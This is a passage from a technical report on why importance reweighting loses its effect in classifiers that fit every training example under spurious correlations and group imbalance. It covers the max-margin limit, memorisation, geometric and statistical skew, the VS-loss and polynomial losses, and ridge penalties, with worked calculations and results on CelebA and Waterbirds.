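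The proof has a weak point in the minority case. Lai and Muthukumar write out the proof for the majority group and state that the minority case follows by identical calculations. But when the features are equally strong and there is no adjustment, the minority's core and spurious contributions almost cancel. The remainder is proportional to n₋, while the slack in the paper's intermediate bounds is a fixed fraction of n. By our reading, the argument as written then works only if the minority share stays above some constant. When Δ₊ and Δ₋ are proportional to group size, the contributions don't cancel this way, so the more important half of the comparison doesn't have this problem. The averaging formula gives the same rate in both cases.

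### Equally strong features

When R_c = R_s, R₋ is zero and one term of E drops out. The table compares no adjustment with adjustments proportional to group size, using the worked example's dimension and group sizes. "Signal needed" is the order of R₊² at which the error starts to vanish.

| | Δ₊ = Δ₋ = 1 | Δ₊ = n₊/n, Δ₋ = n₋/n |
|---|---|---|
| Minority exponent | n₋²R₊²/(dn) | n₋n₊R₊²/(dn) |
| Majority exponent | n₊²R₊²/(dn) | n₋n₊R₊²/(dn) |
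| Signal needed for the minority | dn/n₋² = 200,000 | d/n₋ = 10,000 |
| Signal needed for the majority | d/n = 500 | d/n₋ = 10,000 |

The adjustment multiplies the minority exponent by n₊/n₋, which is 19 here. In the worked example, R₊² is 62,500, which is more than enough for the adjusted classifier but far too small for the unadjusted one. If the majority grows while the number of minority examples stays fixed, the unadjusted classifier's requirement rises in proportion to n, while the adjusted classifier's does not change.

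Solving d/n₋ for the minority count gives n₋ of order d/R₊², the same scaling as the rule from the averaging classifier.

An earlier bound by Behnia and colleagues for the same adjustments doesn't contain n₋. It limits the worst-group error to at most Q(cR₊/√d) for some constant c. Up to constants, this equals the newer bound with one minority example, so it remains valid with more examples but doesn't tighten as they are added. It is also easy to misapply. One illustration in that paper has n₋ of order d^(−3/16), which falls below one as d grows and so isn't a possible number of examples. However, the earlier result needs a core strength of only order log n, while Lai and Muthukumar need order n log n.

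### The simulations

Lai and Muthukumar tested the predictions with the dimension and group sizes of the worked example, averaging over ten trials. Their theorem does not cover this setting even with C = 1, because n log n is about 1,060 while R_c is 125, and n² log n is about 212,000 while d is 100,000. The simulations therefore test whether the scaling holds in a less extreme problem.

One experiment varied the total signal, split equally between the features. Without adjustment, the majority error approached zero when R₊² reached d/n, but the minority error stayed above 10% until R₊² reached dn/n₋², which is 400 times as large. When Δ₊ and Δ₋ were proportional to group size, the two errors fell at similar rates. For the interpolator without adjustment, we calculate a minority error of 10.1% at R₊² = dn/n₋², close to the experimental result. The plain average would have a minority error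 of 23% there, so its formula gives the right order of magnitude at this signal strength but not the right error.

A second experiment fixed R₊ at 250 and Δ₊ at n₊/n, and lowered Δ₋ from n₊/n. The worst-group error fell until Δ₋ reached n₋/n = 0.05. Below that point the majority became the worse group, and its error kept rising.

For the interpolator, the calculated switch comes slightly earlier, at Δ₋ = 0.07, where both groups have an error of 0.9%. At Δ₋ = 0.05, the target scores are 1.05 for the majority and 20 for the minority. The shared signal covers about a third of the majority's target but almost none of the minority's, so minority examples get 27 times the coefficient of majority examples instead of 19 times. The spurious pull reverses, and the error is 0.8% for the minority and 4.6% for the majority.

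This overshoot grows with the spurious strength. If R_s is ten times as large, at 1,250, the same targets give an error of about 21% in the majority group, while targets chosen to make B = 0 still give about 0.9% in both groups. For an interpolator with fixed targets, the spurious strength therefore begins to matter when R_s is of order d/n, well below order d. The condition d ≥ CR₊n excludes that range.

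In the third experiment, which varied n with d = 2n² and a minority share of 4%, adding a ridge penalty lowered the worst-group error. This is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it, because the penalty affects only the constants in the exponent. The overshoot may explain why the error fell. As Minsker and colleagues note, the ridge classifier turns into the averaging classifier as the penalty grows, and with these targets the averaging classifier's weights balance the groups exactly. In the worked example, a very strong penalty would double the exponent, lowering the worst-group error from 4.6% to 0.9%.

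### Fewer dimensions than examples

The same combination of d, n₊ and n₋ appears in problems where the classifier can't fit every label. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study weighted least squares with d below n. Their data have two classes of unequal size instead of a spurious feature, and the intercept favours the larger class. Let n₊ and n₋ be the class sizes, R the squared length of the class mean, and D = (d/4)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). When the weights equalise the two class errors, both are

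Q( R√(1 − D) / √(R + D) ).

This formula differs from the one for weighted averaging only by the factor √(1 − D). That factor makes least squares perform worse than weighted averaging in this model, where the noise is equal in every direction and estimating the covariance from the data doesn't help.

Inverse-frequency weights are too weak here. In one example from the paper, the minority class has 20% of the data, d is a fifth of n, and R is 4. The ratio of the class sizes is 4, but equal errors require a weight of 7. With that weight, the formula above gives an error of 5.5%, compared with a floor of 2.3%. If the minority class has fewer than d/2 examples, no finite weight equalises the errors, however strong the signal. The averaging classifier has no such limit, so it can balance the groups with ten minority examples in 100,000 dimensions.

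Stromberg and colleagues saw the same tendency when they retrained the last layer of an image network to recognise straight hair in CelebA, where 21% of the images show it. The minority class needed a larger weight when they used fewer images for retraining.

### The cost to the majority

Balancing the groups makes the classifier worse on the majority. According to the bounds for equally strong features, the majority error of the unadjusted classifier starts to vanish when R₊² reaches order d/n, the same rate as without a spurious feature. With adjustments proportional to group size, R₊² must reach order d/n₋, because the noise of the heavily weighted minority examples dominates w even though the majority examples are still in the training set.

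Lai and Muthukumar describe this as a trade-off between worst-group robustness and average accuracy. The bounds apply to each group's error, and the effect on average error depends on signal strength. In the worked example, inverse-frequency weights raise the averaging classifier's majority error from practically zero to 0.9%, but they also lower its average error. Without weights, the classifier makes so many mistakes on the minority that its average error is 1.6% on test data with the same 5% minority share.

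With weaker features, weighting makes the average error much worse. At R_c = R_s = 50, the unweighted classifier has a minority error of 42% and an average error of 2.1%, while the weighted one has an error of 17% in both groups. Weighting breaks even on average error at a strength of about 110. For the interpolator, making the targets proportional to 1/n₊ and 1/n₋ raises the average error from 1.3% to 4.4% even at a strength of 125, because of the overshoot.

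## Why do reweighted classifiers that fit every example fall back on the spurious feature?

In the worked example with ten minority examples, inverse-frequency weights cut the averaging classifier's minority error from 32% to 0.9%. But if we put the same weights on the logistic loss and train until the classifier fits every example, they have no effect on the classifier that training converges to. Byrd and Lipton (2019) observed in experiments that weighting the examples made little difference to the final network once it could separate its training data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) set out to explain this result in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

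### How the weights drop out

Let m be an example's score multiplied by its label. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) when m is large and never reaches zero. If a classifier separates the data, doubling its weight vector w doubles every score and lowers the loss on every example. So no finite weight vector minimizes the loss, and gradient descent keeps lengthening w indefinitely.

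Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of w still converges to the max-margin direction. Each update is a sum of the training inputs, in which each input counts in proportion to e^(−m), where m is its score. An example with a score of 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20, so the lowest-scoring examples soon determine almost all of the update. In the limit, w is a combination of only these examples, which are the support vectors of the max-margin classifier.

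Now multiply the loss of every minority example by 19. Since ln 19 = 2.94,

19e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 2.94)),

so the weight does the same as deducting 2.94 from the example's score. That matters a lot when scores are around 1 and hardly at all when they are around 1,000. Scores on separable data grow without limit, so any fixed deduction eventually becomes negligible. Xu and colleagues prove that bounded weights change neither the limit nor the rate of approach. After t steps, their bound on the distance from the max-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, and the weights affect only the constant in front.

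A four-point example from Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, makes this concrete. The core coordinate equals y, the spurious coordinate equals a, and there is no noise. After multiplication by the label, all majority examples lie at (1, 1) and all minority examples at (1, −1). If p is the majority's share of the total weight, the exponential loss is

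p·e^(−(w_c + w_s)) + (1 − p)·e^(−(w_c − w_s)).

For any w_c, this is lowest at w_s = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or 1.47 for a 95% majority. The spurious weight settles there while the core weight keeps growing like log t, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The ratio w_s/w_c is about 24% at t = 1,000, 11% at a million and 5% at a trillion (our calculation). Inverse-frequency weights make p equal to ½, which keeps w_s at zero from the start. Training with or without these weights leads to the same max-margin classifier, which is a good one in this example because it ignores the spurious feature.

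Weights also don't change the least-squares solution when the classifier can fit every target, because they then multiply errors of zero. Gradient descent from zero reaches the shortest interpolating vector with or without them. When no linear classifier can separate the data, some errors remain, and the weights determine how training trades them off against each other. This is why equal weighting worked with unlimited data.

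The logistic result applies to plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can converge to a different classifier. Adding an intercept changes this result only slightly. According to *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025), an intercept with its own learning rate acts like one more input coordinate on a different scale.

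### What it costs to memorise an example

Losing the weights does no harm if the max-margin classifier does well on the minority, but Sagawa and colleagues (2020) explain why it can do very badly there. Their theoretical model has one core coordinate with mean y and variance σ_c², one spurious coordinate with mean a and variance σ_s², and N noise coordinates, each with mean zero and variance V/N. The noise part of an example therefore has squared length of about V for any N. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular.

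The noise part of the max-margin weight vector is a weighted sum of the training examples' noise vectors. An example's coefficient α adds αV to its own score and almost nothing to any other. Sagawa and colleagues count an example as memorised when the size of its coefficient exceeds a fixed threshold, 0.9/V in the main proof. The max-margin problem requires every training score to be at least 1, and a memorised example gets at least 0.9 of that from its own noise.

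Memorising an example makes w longer. If the example's noise contributes s to its score, the squared length of w increases by s²/V. The max-margin classifier fits the training data with the shortest possible w.

Suppose first that a classifier uses the spurious coordinate and not the core one. Sagawa and colleagues assume so little spurious noise that every reading is within 0.2 of ±1. A spurious weight of 1.3125 then gives every majority example a score of at least 1.05, with no memorising. On the minority, the same weight can push the score down to −1.575, so each minority example needs about 2.6 from its own noise. The squared length comes to roughly

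1.7 + 6.8n₋/V.

It grows with the number of minority examples and does not depend on the number of majority examples.

A classifier that uses only the core coordinate has to memorise the examples where that coordinate has the wrong sign, because no core weight can fix them. With σ_c² = 1, these make up 16% of the examples in each group. The classifier's squared length is therefore at least about 0.13n/V, which grows with the size of the whole dataset. A classifier that uses the spurious feature is certain to have a smaller squared length when the minority makes up less than about 2% of the data (our calculation from the constants in the proof).

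Real classifiers can mix the two features. If the noise vectors were exactly perpendicular, an example whose core and spurious coordinates gave it a score m below 1 would need 1 − m from its noise. The max-margin classifier would then minimise

w_c² + w_s² + (1/V) Σ max(0, 1 − m)²,

where the sum runs over all training examples. This derivation is ours. Each example counts once in the sum, whatever weight it had in the logistic loss. When n is much larger than V, the first two terms hardly matter. The overparameterised classifier then treats the core and spurious coordinates just as a two-coordinate classifier would if trained with no weights at all, using the squared shortfall from 1 as its loss. Discarding majority examples does change the sum, which is why undersampling works differently from reweighting.

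The table gives the resulting minority error for σ_c² = 1, a noiseless spurious coordinate, many examples and a very large N. All figures were calculated for this report.

| Minority share | Minority error of the max-margin classifier |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 20% | 39% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 1% | over 99.9% |

With no noise coordinates and plenty of data, reweighted logistic regression would have an error of 16% in every row.

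### The theorem and its conditions

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability, if all of the following hold:

- the majority is at least 2,000/2,001 of the training data
- there are at least 100 minority examples
- σ_c² ≥ 1
- σ_s² ≤ 1/(16 log(100n₊))
- V ≤ n₊/600²
- N is above some threshold N₀

For comparison, they remove the noise coordinates (N = 0), set σ_c² = 1, σ_s² = 0 and the majority share to exactly 2,000/2,001, and let both groups grow without limit. Reweighted logistic regression then has a worst-group error below 1/4, and its weight vector approaches (2, 0), which gives the spurious coordinate no weight. This is due entirely to the reweighting, since unweighted logistic regression on the same two coordinates would misclassify 99.7% of minority examples, according to the formula for unlimited data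 (our calculation).

The conditions are extreme. A majority share of 2,000/2,001 means 2,000 majority examples for each minority one, so the required 100 minority examples imply at least 200,000 majority examples. At that size the spurious variance can be at most 0.0037, which makes the information ratio at least 269. The number of noise coordinates, N, is even more extreme. The proof takes N large enough to keep the inner product of any two noise vectors below V/n⁶. A typical inner product is about V/√N, so N would have to be of order n¹², or more than 10⁶³ (our calculation).

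The ratio of 2,000 comes from the proof's limit on memorising. The max-margin classifier can't be longer than the classifier that uses only the spurious feature, whose squared length is about 6.8n₋/V. Memorising a majority example adds at least 0.81/V to the squared length. The max-margin classifier can therefore memorise at most about 8.4n₋ majority examples, which is under 0.5% of the majority when n₊ is at least 2,000n₋.

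To fit all but about 0.5% of majority examples without memorising them, the classifier must give the majority a mean score from the core and spurious coordinates that is at least 2.5 standard deviations above zero. The core coordinate can contribute at most 1 standard deviation, because σ_c² ≥ 1, so the spurious coordinate must contribute at least 1.5. The spurious contribution changes sign on the minority, so the minority's mean score is at least 0.5 standard deviations below zero, and the classifier gets more than two-thirds of the minority wrong.

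The harm occurs at ratios far below 2,000 to 1. In the limit used for the table above, the minority error already reaches two-thirds at a minority share of about 7.5%. The theorem is best read as a proof that reweighting can fail completely, rather than as a guide to when it starts failing.

It also covers very different problems from the bounds of Lai and Muthukumar, which apply only when the core feature is almost noiseless. Here σ_c² ≥ 1, so the core strength is at most 1 and the error floor is at least 16%. The noise that forces the classifier to memorise is in the core coordinate.

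### The simulations

To test the explanation in less extreme conditions, Sagawa and colleagues ran simulations with n = 3,000 examples, 300 of them in the minority. The inputs had the 100 core and 100 spurious coordinates described earlier, with an information ratio of 100 and an error floor of 16%. To vary model size, they passed the inputs through a layer of random features, which are random weighted sums with negative values set to zero. They fitted reweighted logistic regression to these features with practically no penalty on the weights.

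The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training data. As the number of features grew, worst-group error rose and levelled off at about 55%. Average error, by contrast, was lower for the large models than for the small ones.

The simulation's minority error of 55% is close to what the memorisation argument predicts. Putting the simulation's noise levels and group shares into the squared-shortfall formula gives 58% (our calculation). The formula assumes separate noise coordinates, while the simulation has random features, but Sagawa and colleagues found that the two set-ups behave alike once the models are large enough.

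They also changed the data to see what the harm depends on:

- **Group balance.** With equally large groups, large models had lower worst-group error than any small model. Raising the majority share hurt models of every size, but large models suffered more.
- **Information ratio.** Large models did worse than small ones only when the ratio was about 1 or higher. Raising it had little effect on small models. In the squared-shortfall formula, lowering the ratio from 100 to 1 brings the minority error down from 58% to 35% (our calculation).
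- **No spurious signal.** When they set the mean of the spurious coordinates to zero, the best worst-group error came from a large model.

Model size therefore does harm when the spurious feature lets the classifier fit most of the data with less memorising than it would need with the core feature, but size is not harmful in itself.

Without reweighting, the worst-group error was above 48% at every model size. Reweighting therefore greatly reduced this error in small models, but the improvement disappeared once the models could fit every example.

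### Larger models on CelebA and Waterbirds

The same paper reports the pattern in photographs. These are findings of 2020, on small networks and with the training methods of that time.

On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ten-layer image network with the reweighted loss and varied its width from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Wider networks reached zero training error, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%. The worst group was blond men, the smallest group in the data.

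In an experiment on Waterbirds, reweighted logistic regression was fitted to between 1 and 10,000 random features of a frozen image network's output. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 features that still misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group. Among the models that fitted every training image, the lowest worst-group error was 42.4%. Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

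| | Small model, reweighted | Models that fit everything, reweighted | Unweighted, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% |

The Waterbirds row gives the clearest evidence that the weights lose their effect once a classifier fits every training example, because the classifier there is linear and its features are fixed. Weighting lowers the worst-group error by about 17 percentage points in the best small model, but by less than 2 in the best model that fits every example. The CelebA network learns its own features, so the convergence theorem for linear classifiers doesn't apply to it directly.

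The explanation that classifiers memorise noisy examples is less certain for photographs, because it needs a core feature that is noisier than the spurious one. In Waterbirds, the bird itself determines the label, and a person can tell a gull from a sparrow on any background. Sagawa and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that an accurate classifier based on core features might exist but need a long weight vector, so training doesn't find it.

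### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues examine that possibility in tasks where the core features determine the label perfectly through a linear rule, the spurious feature takes only two values, and the core and spurious features are independent given the label. These conditions rule out the usual reasons for a classifier to use the spurious feature. The max-margin classifier ignores it in the four-point example, the simplest task of this kind, but uses it in a more realistic one.

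That task uses images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. Nagarajan and colleagues turned each image into enough random features to make the classes linearly separable, and added one coordinate that agreed with the label in most training examples. They tested on data in which that coordinate always disagreed with the label. The max-margin classifier's accuracy on this test fell steadily as the correlation between the coordinate and the label in training went from none to perfect.

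Nagarajan and colleagues trace the reliance on the spurious feature to the length of the weight vector. They found that fitting more digit images with the core features alone takes a longer vector, and that the same holds for small colour photographs. Fitting the small minority with core features therefore takes a shorter vector than fitting the whole dataset, a gap they call a geometric skew. The max-margin classifier can keep its weight vector shorter by using the spurious coordinate for most of the majority's score and a short core vector for the minority.

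Let ρ be the length needed to fit the minority with core features, divided by the length needed to fit all the data with them. If the spurious coordinate is ±1, and leaving out some small correction terms, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√ρ ≤ w_s ≤ 1/ρ − 1.

When ρ is 1/16, the spurious weight is at least one half. Flipping the background then lowers the score by at least 1, which removes the entire margin of an example whose score was exactly 1. When ρ is close to 1, the upper bound forces the weight towards zero. The bounds are loose between these values, and the lower bound is uninformative for ρ above 1/4. Nagarajan and colleagues present them as a guide to the mechanism rather than as accurate estimates.

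The memorisation argument has the same structure. If each example adds the same amount to the squared length, ρ is the square root of the minority share, so a 1% minority has ρ = 0.1 and a spurious weight of at least 0.37 (our calculation). But geometric skew is a better candidate explanation for Waterbirds because it doesn't require any example to have a misleading core feature. It is enough that some examples are harder to fit than others and that a larger sample contains more of the hard ones. Nagarajan and colleagues take the growth in length as an observed fact. They suspect that rare, difficult examples cause it but don't prove this.

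### Statistical skew

Memorisation and geometric skew both concern the classifier that training converges to. In practice training stops earlier, which can leave the classifier relying partly on the spurious feature. In the four-point example, the max-margin classifier ignores that feature. But with a 95% majority and without reweighting, the trained classifier's weight on the spurious feature is still a ninth of its weight on the core feature at t = 1,000,000.

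The reliance comes from the first few steps of training. At the start, every example has nearly the same loss, so the update is close to a plain average of the examples and moves the spurious weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the majority share. With a 95% majority, the spurious weight moves 90% as far as the core weight. Later updates correct this imbalance only slowly because the gradient has become tiny by then. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. For their whole class of tasks, they prove that without geometric skew, the ratio of the spurious feature's contribution to the score to that of the core features falls only like 1/ln t, where t is training time. Their upper bound also contains the factor ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for balanced groups and grows with the majority share.

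They isolated the effect in neural networks by copying images. The control dataset contained every image twice, once with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and once with it disagreeing. In the skewed dataset, they duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones by ten to one. Copies don't move the max-margin boundary, so this adds statistical skew without adding geometric skew. On both digits and colour photographs, networks trained on the skewed dataset were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature at test time than networks trained on the control.

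Giving an example a weight of ten has the same effect on the total loss as including it ten times. Inverse-frequency weights therefore remove the statistical skew by giving the two groups equal influence from the first step. They don't change the geometric skew, which depends on which examples are in the training set, not on their weights. The longer a reweighted classifier trains on separable data, the more completely the geometric skew determines its reliance on the spurious feature.

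## What lets a classifier that fits every example still learn the minority?

Weighting examples in the logistic loss stops having an effect on separable data because a weight only shifts an example's score by a fixed amount, while the scores grow without limit. A training method can avoid this by using a loss in which the difference between the groups grows along with the scores, or by keeping the scores small with a penalty on the weight vector or early stopping.

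### Multiplying the output

The VS-loss (vector-scaling loss), which Kini and colleagues proposed in 2021, changes the loss. Behnia and colleagues write it as

ω·log(1 + e^(−Δm + ι)),

where m is the score multiplied by the label, and each group has its own weight ω, multiplier Δ and additive term ι. With Δ = 1 and ι = 0 this is ordinary reweighting. With Δ = 1 and ι free it is the logit-adjusted loss, or LA-loss, which shifts the output without rescaling it.

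For large scores, the VS-loss is close to ωe^ι·e^(−Δm). The additive term ι then acts as a weight, e^ι, and loses its effect in the same way, while the multiplier Δ keeps its effect. Suppose Δ₊ = 0.95 and Δ₋ = 0.05, the group shares in a dataset with a 5% minority. A majority and a minority example have comparable influence on the update only while the difference between 0.95m₊ and 0.05m₋ stays bounded. As both scores grow, the minority score must therefore approach 19 times the majority score. An additive term instead fixes the difference between the two scores, so their ratio tends to 1.

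Kini and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the VS-loss converges to the direction of the shortest w for which Δm is at least 1 on every training example. The score m must therefore be at least 1/Δ, which here is about 1.05 for the majority and 20 for the minority. The values of ω and ι don't affect the limit.

Such unequal targets help when the classifier fits each example mainly through that example's own noise, but they can do harm elsewhere. In the noiseless four-point example, the max-margin classifier already ignores the spurious feature. With these multipliers, we calculate a core weight of 10.5 and a spurious weight of −9.5, so the classifier now relies on the spurious feature in reverse.

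Additive terms still matter before training converges. In the exponential version of the loss that Behnia and colleagues analyse, an example's influence on the first update from w = 0 is proportional to ωΔe^ι. A multiplier alone therefore gives a minority example a nineteenth of a majority example's initial influence, when the minority example should have more. Setting ι = −2 ln Δ, which their theorem allows, makes the initial influence 1/Δ, so training starts with inverse-frequency weights (our calculation).

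An experiment in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* is consistent with this account. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) trained networks on photographs of cats and dogs, with ten cats for every dog, until the networks fitted every image. They then tested them on equal numbers of cats and dogs. Ordinary cross-entropy had an error of 39.5%. Multipliers alone gave 39.8%, additive terms alone 33.1%, and the VS-loss, which combines the two, 30.7%. Most of the improvement came from the additive terms, although in the linear theory they have no effect on the limit. A network that has just fitted its training set can still be far from that limit. The VS-loss was also hard to tune. Its best error was 41.4% over roughly the range of settings that its inventors had recommended.

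### The bounds for the VS-loss and the additive loss

The upper bound of Behnia and colleagues for the VS-loss, Q(cR₊/√d) for some constant c, requires conditions on both the training and the data. The multipliers must be within a factor of two of the group shares, ωe^ι must be inversely proportional to Δ², and gradient descent must start at zero and take small steps. The conditions on n and d are the same as Lai and Muthukumar's. The proof tracks each example's influence through training and shows that the minority examples keep a total influence comparable to the majority's. Behnia and colleagues say that the condition on ω and ι may be an artefact of this method. It probably is for the final classifier, since the limit doesn't depend on either parameter.

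The guarantee still holds if a small fraction ξ of the training labels are flipped at random. The bound rises only to ξ + Q(cR₊/√d), even though the classifier also fits the wrong labels.

For the additive loss they prove a lower bound under the same conditions on the data. Whatever the weights and additive terms, the worst-group error is at least

Q( cR₊√(n/d) · (1/τ + R₋/R₊ + c₁√(log(n/δ)/R₊)) ),

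where τ = n₊/n₋ is the imbalance, δ the allowed probability of failure and c₁ another constant. With equally strong features and a negligible last term, the number inside Q is of order n₋R₊/√(nd). The unadjusted interpolator has the same rate, as it should if additive terms drop out.

To show how much the two losses can differ, Behnia and colleagues set n = d^(1/8), R₊ = d^(3/4), R₋ = 0 and τ = d^(5/16). At d = 100,000, this gives four training examples in total and 37 majority examples for each minority one, so there is less than one minority example. This illustration, mentioned earlier, therefore can't show that extreme scarcity is harmless.

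Correcting the group size also removes the contrast between the two losses. With at least one minority example, τ is at most about d^(1/8), and the lower bound on the additive loss's error then tends to zero. By Lai and Muthukumar's rate, the unadjusted classifier also succeeds. Other exponents do separate the losses. With n = d^(1/4), R₊ = d^(9/16) and τ = d^(3/16), the number of minority examples grows as d^(1/16). The VS-loss error then tends to zero, while the additive-loss error stays above a positive constant (our calculation).

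The accompanying simulation uses 200 examples, equally strong features and R₊ = d^0.6/4. The imbalance is either fixed (at 50 according to the figure's caption, 30 according to the text) or grows as d^0.3. Behnia and colleagues computed the limiting classifiers directly instead of running gradient descent. They report that the additive loss did not improve as the dimension grew, while the VS-loss error became vanishingly small.

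At a fixed imbalance, the additive loss should perform better as the dimension d grows, though too slowly to notice. With four minority examples, the formula for the unweighted averaging classifier gives minority errors of 45%, 43% and 40% at dimensions of ten thousand, a hundred thousand and a million (our calculation). The VS-loss bound also tightens slowly in this design, because R₊/√d rises by only 26% for each tenfold increase in d.

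### A loss with a slower tail

Wang and colleagues keep ordinary weights and replace the exponential tail of the loss. Above a threshold β, their loss is

1 / (m − β + 1)^α,

with α > 0. Below β it can be any decreasing curve that joins smoothly and keeps the whole loss convex. If every score is large and doubles, every example's loss falls by about the same factor, 2^α, so an example with 19 times the weight still has 19 times the loss at the same score. Gradient descent on separable data converges to the unit vector w that minimises the sum of (weight)/m^α over the training examples, among vectors that classify all of them correctly. This direction depends on the weights but not on β, the starting point or the shape of the loss below β.

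Inverse-frequency weights are too weak for this loss. With α = 1, an example's coefficient in w is proportional to its weight divided by m². In high dimensions, m comes mostly from the example's own noise, so m is roughly proportional to the coefficient. The weight is therefore roughly proportional to the cube of the coefficient. Giving minority examples τ times the coefficient of majority examples requires giving them about τ³ times the weight. Our extension of this argument to other values of α gives τ^(α+2).

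In the worked example with ten minority examples among 200, a weight of 19 gives a minority error of about 9%, compared with 26% for the max-margin classifier. The cubed weight, 6,859, lowers the minority error to 0.8% and raises the majority error to 2.9% (our calculation). The majority now has the higher error because the shared signal already supplies part of its score, so the cube rule overshoots a little.

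Wang and colleagues prove their theorem for two classes of unequal size, with mean vectors at right angles and of equal length. The result nevertheless applies to spurious features of the same strength as the core. After multiplication by the label, the majority mean μ_c + μ_s and the minority mean μ_c − μ_s also have equal length and are at right angles when R_c = R_s (correspondence made here). In the notation of the Gaussian model, weights within a factor of two of τ³ give an average error over equally common groups of at most

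exp(−c(n/τ)R₊²/d).

When the minority is small, n/τ is close to n₋, so this is again the minority-count rule. For the max-margin classifier, Wang and colleagues prove that the same average is at least 1/8 once τ exceeds a constant times R₊√(n/d). Their proof assumes severe conditions, with R₊ of at least order n² log n and d of at least order nR₊.

In their simulation, with a million dimensions and 100 examples, the cubed weight had the lowest error at every imbalance they tried. A weight of τ also did well when the imbalance was small.

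The neural network experiments used 2% of CelebA, with 33 images in the smallest group, and a test set with equal groups. When the networks were trained past the point of fitting every image, cross-entropy gave an average error of 20.4% without weights, 20.7% with inverse-frequency weights and 21.3% with squared weights. With the polynomial loss, the same weights reduced average error from 21.5% to 19.3% and 17.3%, respectively. After tuning, worst-group error was still high, at 46.7% for the polynomial loss and 48.7% for the VS-loss, compared with 56.9% for weighted cross-entropy.

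### Penalties and early stopping

A penalty on the squared length of w restores the weights without any change of loss. Suppose training minimises

Σ ωᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ωᵢ is the weight of example i. Let zᵢ be its input multiplied by its label. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

w = (1/λ) Σ ωᵢzᵢ / (1 + e^(mᵢ)).

A large λ makes w short, so all the scores are close to zero and each fraction 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)) is close to one half. Then w is approximately (1/2λ) Σ ωᵢzᵢ, which points in the same direction as the averaging classifier with weights ωᵢ.

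Early stopping has the same effect. One gradient step from w = 0 with step size η gives exactly (η/2) Σ ωᵢzᵢ. In later steps, examples with high scores contribute less to the gradient. Heavily weighted examples reach high scores soonest, so their advantage shrinks as training continues.

The table shows this change in the worked example, where R_c = R_s = 125, each majority example has weight 1/190 and each minority example has weight 1/10. We calculated all the figures with the high-dimensional approximation used for interpolators.

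| Penalty λ | Minority coefficient relative to majority | Minority error |
|---|---|---|
| no limit | 19 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 15 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 9% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 18% |
| 0.000001 | 1.6 | 23% |
| towards 0 | 1.44 | 26% |

The penalty has to be about as large as the heaviest weight times d, here 10,000, for the weights to have almost their full effect. A much weaker penalty can seem large and still leave most of the problem unsolved. The slow change at the bottom of the table also shows how far logistic training has to go to reach its max-margin limit.

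A classifier with a strong penalty can still fit every training example, although Wang and colleagues describe strong penalties and early stopping as methods that partly restore the weights but don't fit the training set. In the worked example, the classifier fits all 200 training examples at every penalty in the table. Even as λ tends to infinity, a typical majority training example has a score more than seven standard deviations above zero, because its own noise is part of w (our calculation). The same penalty does leave some examples misclassified when the core feature is noisier and there are many examples for each effective noise dimension.

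The penalty restores the effect of any weights in the loss, but it does not protect the minority by itself. Without weights, a strong penalty in the worked example leads to the plain averaging classifier and raises the minority error from 26% to 32%.

According to Wang and colleagues, Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 experiments showed that reweighting needs regularisation to be effective, but in Lai and Muthukumar's analysis a ridge penalty changes only the constants in the error exponent. These findings are compatible because Lai and Muthukumar's estimator already has the group adjustment in its target scores. In the worked example, its minority examples have 27 times the coefficient of majority examples without a penalty and still 19 times with a very strong one. Under the reweighted logistic loss, the same change in penalty raises the ratio from 1.44 to 19, which is enough to change the rate.

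Networks also benefit from early stopping. In Wang and colleagues' CelebA experiment, choosing the training step with the best weighted validation accuracy lowered the error of weighted cross-entropy from 20.7% to 15.1%. Switching to the polynomial loss in networks trained to the end gave a smaller improvement. With early stopping and squared weights, the two losses had similar errors, 14.9% for cross-entropy and 14.1% for the polynomial loss. On cats and dogs, early stopping lowered the error of weighted cross-entropy from 42.2% to 37.5%.

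### When a penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature

In regression without weights or groups, a ridge penalty can instead increase reliance on the spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli measure this reliance with a covariance, which averages zero for unpenalised least squares with enough examples. As the penalty grows, the covariance first rises and then falls back towards zero.

A very strong penalty lowers the covariance by shrinking the model's whole output, so that fall is not evidence of robustness. Meanwhile, the direction of the weight vector approaches that of the plain average of label times input, which has a spurious part whenever the spurious features correlate with the label (our calculation). A classifier that uses only the sign of the output would still rely on the spurious features.

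Bombari and Mondelli also bound the classifier's reliance on spurious features in terms of the data. Their bound grows with the variance of the spurious features in their most variable direction, which they interpret as a measure of how simple those features are. It shrinks when the spurious features vary more independently of the core. To test the role of simplicity, they whitened the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs to different degrees, and stronger whitening reduced the reliance. The same analysis implies that stopping unweighted training early can favour an easy spurious feature, because gradient descent on the squared loss fits the most variable directions first.

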